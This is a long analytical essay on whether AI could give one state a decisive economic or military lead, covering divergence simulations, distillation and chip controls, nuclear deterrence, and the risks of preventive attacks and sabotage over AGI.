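Here y is the gap in income, which depends on technology, deployment and a fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

y = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (x + z)

The three λ terms are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. A gap with a negative λ shrinks, as it would if the follower copied the leader's technology. At −0.14, the gap halves in five years. The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, hardware limits its deployment, and h replaces z in the first equation.

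A small initial lead grows without limit if any of three conditions holds:

1. λx is positive. A lead in AI then helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. With the values that the simulations allow for the other terms, this is enough by itself.
2. Hardware is plentiful and β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Use and improvement reinforce each other faster than copying closes the two gaps.
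3. Hardware is scarce and β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). The leader reinvests its higher income in hardware quickly enough to stay ahead.

The second condition is easier to meet than one might expect, because the lead can grow even when each gap would shrink by itself. Suppose copying closes the technology and deployment gaps at 20% a year, so λx and λz are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. The lead disappears if β and ρ are both 0.1, since their product is only 0.01, but it grows if both are 0.3, since their product is then 0.09.

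In the third condition, the outcome can depend on how much of its output a country is willing to invest. If λx and λh are −0.2 and β is 0.5, the lead grows when μ is above 0.057, which under Sytsma's scaling means spending about an extra 6% of output on AI infrastructure. Scarce hardware can therefore protect a leader rather than hold it back. Slow investment in ordinary capital, by contrast, only delays the widening of the income gap.

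### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. Each run simulated twenty years, and the leader started between three months and two years ahead. The lead eventually disappeared in about 21% of the runs and kept growing in the other 79%.

A lead can grow and still be small. In 28% of all runs, the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold income gap, and the leader's income after twenty years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. China is on course to gain about that much on the United States in the ten years to 2027. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. From an equal start, that requires growing about 26 percentage points faster each year for twenty years.

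A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. The share in which the lead disappeared barely changed. In this model, the feedback terms determine whether the two blocs diverge, and the head start affects how far.

Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the hundredfold outcomes, largely because of the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws, and whenever it was positive the lead was certain to grow. The share of runs that produced an outcome is therefore not the probability that it will happen.

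Separating the two kinds of run is more informative. The first two rows below use the number of draws that the range implies.

| | AI improves itself faster than rivals copy it | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Share of these that reached a hundredfold gap | about 78% | about 5% |
| Typical time to reach it | about 10 years | about 14.5 years |

A reader who thinks there is only a 10% chance that λx will be positive would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of 51%. The 13% still depends on Sytsma's other ranges, including those for β and ρ, which run from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence for estimating either.

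The upper limit of 0.50 has a more definite origin, but it too depends on guesses. AI software has recently become about twice as efficient every six months. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of that half would remain as a lead after rivals had copied the rest. Together these assumptions give 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. METR estimated a doubling in the speed of progress for Anthropic, which would give 0.17. If rivals had the same speed-up, or copied everything, the figure would be zero or less. Choosing a value for λx therefore means assuming, before the simulation begins, whether copying keeps pace.

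Other assumptions push the results toward divergence. The largest head starts leave the leader with technology more than seven times as good as the follower's after two years. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly, though Sytsma shows that a decisive lead is still possible without this assumption. It leaves out third countries and trade between the blocs, so the forces that Davidson's critics emphasize appear only indirectly, in the rates at which gaps close.

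### Stopping a lead that has begun to grow

Sytsma also took the simulations that ended in a hundredfold gap and had the follower intervene once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slowed the leader's research and made it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", it kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

| Policy, at full strength | Hundredfold gaps averted, with self-improving AI | Without it |
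|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial at full strength nearly always worked if the lead came from reinvestment, although only about 80 runs were of this kind. With self-improving AI, it usually failed to prevent the hundredfold gap and instead delayed it by just over a year on average. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small averted about a quarter of the hundredfold outcomes with self-improving AI.

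Denial's weak effect on self-improving AI also comes partly from an assumption. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, which makes little difference when λx may be as high as 0.5. An embargo that cut a country off from advanced chips might slow its research far more.

These simulations assume that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can restrict the leader's access to chips and supplies, which may be hard in practice. American controls on chip exports to China work the other way, with the leader in AI restricting the follower. China could try to restrict American supplies by withholding the minerals and components that it dominates, but the model doesn't consider whether a follower has such means. It also leaves out military attack, which a government might consider if economic measures failed.

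A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses the model to distinguish the gap in technology from the gaps in deployment and hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, closed part of the technology gap by coming close to the best American models despite export controls, but this doesn't mean that China closed the other two gaps. A country that builds infrastructure quickly and uses AI throughout its industry might also gain an economic lead without ever having the best model, which could favor China.

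### Distillation and chip controls

The most direct evidence on the technology gap comes from 2026, and so far it favors the view that rivals copy. Much of the copying is done by distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

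Training a model on a rival's answers can take little material. For one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach appeals to Chinese teams because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it as often as they like.

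Distillation counts against Kokotajlo's claim that copying runs at human speed, because the American model generates the training material and Chinese companies have developed software to automate the process. A better American model also generates better training material, so the follower benefits from the leader's progress without having to understand it. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it would not work in the situation Kokotajlo had in mind, where a laboratory keeps its best model for its own research.

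A country that depends on distillation can follow the leader closely but has difficulty overtaking it. Even with access to the leading model, distillation can't reproduce all of that model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could discourage original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

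The importance of distillation is also in dispute. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, the United States could widen its lead considerably by policing access to its models, but much of China's progress would continue anyway if the other two are right.

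The followers' lag is easier to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match proprietary models' scores. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the real gap, because distillation is good at preserving selected skills, which are what tests measure. They also exclude unreleased models.

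Delays of this length would matter little for national output unless growth became extraordinarily fast. The table compares two economies on the same growth path, one a fixed time behind the other. It includes a nine-month delay because *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models that far behind.

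| Yearly growth of both economies | Output ratio, 93 days behind | Output ratio, nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 30% | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| 100% | 1.19 | 1.68 |
| 900% (output rises tenfold) | 1.80 | 5.6 |

A 93-day delay would double the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's only if both economies grew about fifteenfold in a year. At 30% growth, even a nine-month delay would shift that ratio by less than China would gain on the United States in ten years at today's growth rates. But if a country's companies adopt AI slowly, or it lacks the chips to run AI everywhere, its economy may trail by years even if its best models trail by months.

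The gap in ability can also grow while the delay in months stays the same. If AI progress doubles in speed and the follower is still three months behind, it is behind by twice as much progress. The same happens to the smaller economy in Davidson's equation, which is always five years behind.

Chip controls affect the hardware gap instead. The United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026, and China already has far less computing power. In Sytsma's model, this gap is dangerous for the follower if the leader's extra hardware earns income that pays for more hardware. Distillation offsets part of the gap because smaller, distilled models need less computing power to run. AsiaOne also describes official encouragement of distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for China's huge manufacturing sector. If that succeeds, China could use AI as widely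 as the United States with fewer chips, though it would still have less computing power for research.

Copying also goes in both directions. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Like trade, this exchange makes it harder for either country to get far ahead, and both would lose something if their governments ended it.

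None of this shows what would happen if the United States made the large effort to block diffusion that Davidson describes. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They ask whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down. The same division matters if American companies speed up and withhold their models, since China would then lose much of what it gets from the United States and have to rely on its homegrown capability. They consider distillation especially important because it probably contributes a lot and looks relatively easy to restrict. The surest way to restrict it would be to stop selling access to the best models, but American companies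 would then lose revenue and leave foreign customers to their Chinese competitors.

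## Would a much larger economy be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival?

If copying fails and one state's economy pulls far ahead, its rival may still have nuclear weapons. James Fearon, who explained preventive war as a commitment problem, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even massive growth driven by AGI would give a state no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed enemy. He extends this argument to superintelligence.

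### Punishment without victory

States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could do much harm to its cities. A state's security therefore depended on the size of its forces compared with the attacker's, and in the long run on its population and output. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed this because states can use them to destroy cities without first winning on the battlefield. A state that would certainly lose a conventional war can still do unbearable damage to an invader.

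North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, yet nobody can safely invade it. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. That is ten times the gap that Sytsma's simulations counted as extreme, and Washington still hasn't been able to stop North Korea's weapons program. But North Korea is an imperfect test of the theory, because it can also bombard Seoul with conventional weapons, and nobody invaded it in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006.

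Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a conflict between nuclear states to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. If an attacker thinks nuclear war would be 50 times as bad as backing down, it should back down once standing firm carries more than a 2% risk of nuclear war. A government that faces overthrow may think nuclear war only twice as bad as defeat, so it would accept a risk of up to 50%. The outcome depends on how much each side cares about the dispute, not on its economic output, and governments usually care most about their own survival.

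Extra output would therefore make conquest possible only if it paid for a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons, or a defense that stopped nearly all of them. Otherwise the enemy would keep a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

### Why a disarming strike is so hard

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and silos at almost the same moment. If the target had 110 submarines and launchers, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be 33%. At 95% each, it would be 0.4%, and at 99.9%, about 90%. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. If a single hidden flaw could make many attempts fail together, complete success would be more likely, but so would a catastrophic failure that left many weapons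 intact. According to Winter-Levy, one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

No government could rehearse a disarming strike realistically. Air traffic controllers improve a complicated system by running it every day, but a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy that is hiding things. AI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would rest on guesses about what the enemy had hidden, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether its estimate of success was right. The target can make the problem harder by adding decoys and making some choices at random. Even a superintelligence could not predict where a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

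Fearon argues that states can protect their nuclear weapons from hacking by air-gapping the systems that control them, which means physically disconnecting those systems from outside networks. Some radio links have to remain, but he expects governments to find ways to protect them, such as combining encryption with printed tables of random codes. Even disabling an enemy's communications would only give an attacker time to destroy its weapons. Some states have also prepared to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone.

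Fearon says he isn't sure what a state could do if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of its weapons. Short of that, his argument gives good reason to think no attacker could be confident of success. The argument is less reassuring if a leader would accept poor odds or trust an AI's estimate too readily.

### Submarines and mobile launchers

Much of the technical debate is about missile submarines because they are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, in *Transparent Oceans?*, warned that the task of keeping submarines hidden from new sensors "may be insuperable". Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a state with a large lead in AI might find them. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface. Laser satellites would detect submarines as deep as 200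 meters in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them.

Recent specialist studies are more skeptical. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum, space-based and acoustic sensors as well as AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's sounds, improved detection, and that the improvement was gradual. It considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) expects them to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, partly because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant oceans. New sensors should therefore help a state guard its own submarines before they help an enemy hunt them. China is developing a network of sensors from the seabed to space, but *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that it is still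 at the research and prototype stage.

Such forecasts may not hold if AI greatly speeds up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress at today's pace in the following decade, before the last of America's twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines first deploys. Stefanick's 20 years of safety would shrink to two if research were the only constraint. But someone would still have to build the sensors and place them across the oceans, and research can't change how sound travels through water. The defender faces delays too, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025).

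Mobile launchers are probably easier to find than submarines. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could use them to shrink the area an attacker has to search. Many countermeasures are simple. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, mentions netting over roads and dummy vehicles. But a state takes countermeasures only if it knows it is in danger. It would notice new sensors in its waters, but might not notice that a rival had better software for analyzing data the rival already collected.

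China and Russia depend on mobile launchers, and the United States has none. Chinese and Russian submarines are also easier to detect than American ones, which is one reason they stay close to home. An American lead in AI would therefore endanger China's deterrent more than an equal Chinese lead would endanger America's.

### Interceptors against warheads

Missile defense has usually been a bad bargain because stopping a missile costs more than building one. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like President Trump's proposed Golden Dome would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years. More than 60% of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. That is over $70 billion for each missile they could engage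 at once. The program's head puts the total cost at $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The CBO said even the $1.191 trillion system "would not be impenetrable", especially against a large attack by a major power, Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reported.

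Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defense cost-effective, using the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If a lead in AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would lower the interceptor's price to that of the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks optimistic. Production makes up 31% to 51% of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, so even free research and administration would cut total costs only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and assembly.

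Faster growth would also let the leader buy more interceptors. Suppose two states start with equal output, and the leader has 100 interceptors that each stop one warhead. Its rival wants ten warheads to get through, so it needs 110 warheads, and keeping them costs 0.2% of its output a year. Over the next ten years the rival grows at 2% a year, and the leader's spending on interceptors rises in line with its output. The table shows what the rival then needs.

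| Leader's yearly growth | Warheads the rival needs | Cost as a share of its output | Cost if interceptors also become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 132 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 269 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 1,389 | 2.1% | 21% |

The rival can still afford its deterrent if the leader's only advantage is growth, even at 30% a year. It might not be able to if the leader also has cheap interceptors, because the deterrent would then take 21% of the rival's output, a larger share than the CIA thought the Soviet Union spent on its entire armed forces in the 1980s. This example favors the leader, because real interceptors often miss, and decoys indistinguishable from warheads would sharply cut the rival's costs.

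A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defenses. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defenses could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Smuggling seems a poor substitute for missiles, because a hidden bomb deters an enemy only if the enemy suspects it is there, and that suspicion would set off a search and perhaps a war.

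### What partial protection would buy

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether a first strike or missile defense has to be nearly perfect to matter. The dominant academic view is that it does, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

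In Fearon's auction, a state that could limit the damage from a nuclear war would accept a higher risk of one. The attacker that thought nuclear war 50 times as bad as backing down would accept a risk of 2%. If strikes and interceptors reduced the expected harm by 90%, nuclear war would be only five times as bad, and the attacker would accept 20%. It would then win a dispute over an island for which the other side would risk no more than 10%, though it would still lose to a government that was fighting for survival and would accept 50%. A richer state could therefore gain bargaining power long before it could disarm its rival.

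Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, but expects the threatened state to respond. It could build more weapons, move its launchers faster or give more officers the authority to fire. Each response protects the deterrent but has a drawback, and the last two make an accident more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state afraid of losing its weapons has to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

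### Conquest, coercion and influence

Whether a lead is "decisive" depends on what the leading state wants. To conquer a nuclear-armed rival, it would need to be able to destroy nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them afterward, and its leader would have to be willing to rely on that ability. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even when they had a nuclear monopoly.

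Smaller territorial gains are more plausible. Fearon thinks AI could help a state take land its nuclear-armed opponent doesn't regard as vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favor defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. India struck infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

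Coercion means using threats or harm to make a rival change its policy. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". If a demand threatens something vital, the target can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war, but that threat is much less believable against smaller harms. No government would plausibly start a nuclear war because it had lost a supplier, and China's nuclear weapons haven't stopped the United States from restricting China's access to advanced chips. A much richer state could close its markets, withhold components and disrupt computer networks, keeping each step too small to justify a nuclear threat. It might win a trade concession or a limit on arms this way, but probably not a surrender.

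Nuclear weapons protect a state least against losing influence over other countries. A state with ten times its rival's output can offer third countries a bigger market, larger loans and better technology, and the rival can't credibly threaten nuclear war to keep its partners. A lead could therefore be decisive in RAND's economic sense without being enough for the complete world domination Bostrom describes.

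The state with the larger economy could also try to influence people inside the rival's society. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective, but thinks it would more likely leave people divided and distrustful than win them over to a foreign government's views. Individuals and small groups could use the same tools, so the state with the larger economy would not necessarily benefit most.

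## Would states attack to stop an AI-driven growth gap?

A state with a secure nuclear deterrent could probably survive being outgrown, but its leaders might not believe that and might attack while they still saw a chance of stopping their rival. Most writers on AI and war focus on a more specific fear, that a rival is about to build AGI or superintelligence first. A government that expected such a breakthrough would have much more reason to attack than one that only saw a rival's GDP pulling ahead.

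### A slow gap and a sudden breakthrough

A gap in output grows too gradually to create a deadline for attacking. At today's growth rates, China's share of the two countries' combined output, at purchasing-power parity, rises by about half a percentage point a year. Even if one of two equal economies grew at 30% a year and the other at 2%, the faster one's share would rise by only six points in the first year. In the earlier model of preventive war, a boom like that justified an attack only because the declining state looked eight years ahead, and few governments would trust a growth forecast that far ahead.

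An attacker would also have to wreck much of a country to stop its economy from growing, because that growth comes from thousands of factories, offices and power plants.

A state that expects a rival to make an AI breakthrough has a deadline for attacking and a specific target. Under the same model's assumptions, a state has reason to attack an equally strong rival if it expects the rival's chance of winning a war to jump from 50% to 63% within a year. If AGI would raise that chance to 90%, the state only has to believe there is a one-in-three chance that the rival will have AGI next year. The target would be the data centers where the rival trains its models, much as Israel's target in 1981 was a reactor that Iraq was about to fuel.

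The deadline may be less definite than it looks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, and that its benefits will take years to turn into products and weapons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. But Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. In that case, there would be no particular date when a rival's AGI became dangerous, and any deadline would be one that fearful leaders had imagined.

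### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, contributed a chapter to the volume by Kreps and colleagues. His central argument is that stability depends on what decision-makers believe and expect about AGI, whatever it can actually do. Fearon may be right that AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, but a government that thought its rival was about to use AGI to disarm it could still attack. Conversely, a real danger gives leaders no motive to attack if they don't believe in it. Predicting an attack therefore requires paying at least as much attention to what governments think as to what the technology can do.

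Neither government seems to believe that it faces a deadline. According to Mazarr, American officials and AI executives assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of official thinking in China describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In August, CNAS found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. These beliefs could change quickly in response to news such as METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic has sped up, especially if Beijing doesn't distinguish between an American company and the American state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which found that they consistently connected the company's abilities with American state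 power.

People who warn governments about AGI may help create the belief that leads a state to attack. The newsletter Import AI describes this as a trap for AI policy specialists, who must either tell leaders how powerful AI could become or leave them unprepared for it. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall reports that talk of bombing data centers has already spread from war colleges and Silicon Valley to capitals around the world, and he calls such talk irresponsible.

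Sarah Kreps, who wrote the first chapter in the same volume as Mueller's, thinks the main danger is ambiguity. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, so they are likely to miscalculate. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because it would shorten this period and give both sides the same picture of the risks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in another chapter that speed is itself a danger, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He sees this happening already.

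Kreps is more convincing about transparency than about speed. A faster race shortens the ambiguous period, but it also leaves governments less time to check an alarming report. Competition also tends to reduce transparency, as when Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence. And ambiguity doesn't always favor attack. Uncertainty about China's nuclear facilities helped to restrain American officials in 1964, while suspicion of a hidden Iraqi program encouraged an invasion in 2003. Much depends on whether a government that can't find evidence of a threat assumes it is safe or suspects its rival of hiding something.

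Officials would have to form these beliefs from technical claims that few of them could check. In Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants had to judge whether the timeline of a Chinese crash program toward AGI was realistic. At the same time, an American company was using similar claims to ask for government support, which gave it an interest in making the Chinese program sound close to success.

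### Would rivals sabotage each other?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence before it could succeed. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect the sabotage to range from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers, and the threat of it to deter states from making such a bid. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

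IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the proposal's prediction from its recommendation. The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the two countries advance slowly together under that threat. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the arrangement too dangerous to encourage.

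Mazarr, Mueller and Iskander Rehman criticized the idea in a 2025 essay for RAND, and Mazarr has since restated their objections. They argued that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for striking. The threat might also fail to deter, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could then prevent the attack. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity.

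The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Under MAIM each side threatens to act first, rather than to retaliate as under MAD. This makes good information essential, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues, because the United States and China would both have to recognize when to intervene. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require either side to judge how close the other is to a scientific breakthrough.

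An attack is therefore most likely to cause a long delay early in a project, when the evidence that the project is dangerous is weakest. The evidence improves later, but by then an attack is less useful. A finished model is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies elsewhere, so destroying the data center that trained it would not destroy the model. The attacker would have to keep destroying the computers that run it.

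In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) build a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to three scenarios in which pressure to act might end in fighting. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. In the bargaining models, an attack is more tempting if the expected shift in power is large, sudden and lasting, if force can stop it, and if the attacker expects to suffer little. AGI might produce such a shift, but force would not reliably stop it, and using force against a nuclear power could be ruinous.

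They also find that states are more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The state without AGI has more to fear, but the state that has it knows that the technology works and what a rival would need to build it. It may also have new weapons or hacking tools that would make an attack more likely to succeed. Although it is ahead, it has a declining state's motive for preventive war, because its advantage will shrink as the rival catches up.

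If so, the copying that keeps output gaps small could also create the kind of deadline that has preceded past attacks. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, so whichever country reached AGI first might have only months before it lost its monopoly. But the best historical comparison is reassuring, because the United States knew its four-year nuclear monopoly would end and still did not attack the Soviet Union.

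MAIM is more compatible with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion than it seems. Sabotage includes hacking and covert operations, which states carry out against each other in peacetime, so it could be common even if war remained unlikely. The two views conflict mainly over whether a government would bomb its rival's data centers if its covert efforts failed.

### Games about the race

Researchers at RAND have used game theory to study why rivals might race or sabotage each other even if both would prefer not to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other adopts the technology later and receives B.

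Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 100 and B is 40. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to build AGI first, and a country that accelerates alone always wins. AGI built in a hurry is more dangerous, which harms both countries by an amount C.

| Choices | Payoffs if C is 20 | Payoffs if C is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 each | 70 each |
| Only one accelerates | 80 for that country, 20 for the other | 60 for that country, 0 for the other |
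| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If C is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would get 70 by keeping to the baseline. If C is 40, a country that trusts its rival to keep to the baseline prefers to do the same (70 against 60), but one that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too (30 against 0). An agreement could then hold, but only if each side believed that the other would keep it. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable once countries think the risks of haste outweigh the advantage of being first, but that countries may still race.

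In this version, cooperation becomes possible when C passes half the difference between A and B, which is 30. If the loser could copy the technology quickly and B rose to 80, the threshold would fall to 10, and even the smaller danger would be enough. Secrecy and export controls lower B, so they give both countries more reason to race. A leader would have to weigh this against the larger lead gained by blocking diffusion.

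The model by Abraham and colleagues does not include attacks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, includes the option for the United States and China to sabotage each other. Economic growth is fastest when both cooperate, but in a single round each side prefers sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that depend on an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

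In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can cooperate because each can punish cheating later. That mechanism would fail if one round could give a player a lead so large that the other could no longer retaliate, which is what people fear about AGI. Root finds that the two countries could still have a reason to cooperate on stopping AI's spread when the model includes dangers that build up for both, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

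None of these games provides a probability of war, because the results follow from payoffs that the modelers chose. They do show that even two cautious governments could end up sabotaging each other if neither could trust the other to hold back.

### From faster racing to war

A government that feared losing would have several options short of war, and it would probably try them roughly in order of risk. The least risky is to speed up its own AI development. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, participants often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to classified data. Such measures are unlikely to start a war, and they are useful even if the fear of losing proves unfounded. But they give a rival that sees them more reason to believe it is in a race.

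A state that falls behind could also turn to espionage. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's own alleged theft of American technology would justify this, but admits that American intelligence agencies haven't been organized for technological espionage for decades. China might find theft easier. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford judges that under current security China could very likely steal an American model, because the model is a set of files.

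Stealing AI technology is safer for both sides than destroying it, because theft closes the gap while the leader keeps what it has. A state that expects to steal the technology has less reason to bomb it, so weak security in American laboratories may make an attack less likely, though it also makes a lasting lead harder to achieve. But a criminal group or a much more reckless government could steal the same files. A stolen model is also worth less to a country that lacks the chips to run it widely.

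Cyber sabotage is riskier than theft because it does damage. Stokes writes in the CNAS report that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Mueller points out that the victim of a hack, sabotage or assassination might not be able to prove who was responsible, so threats of punishment deter less and covert action becomes more attractive. But a company whose training run failed for ordinary technical reasons might wrongly blame a rival.

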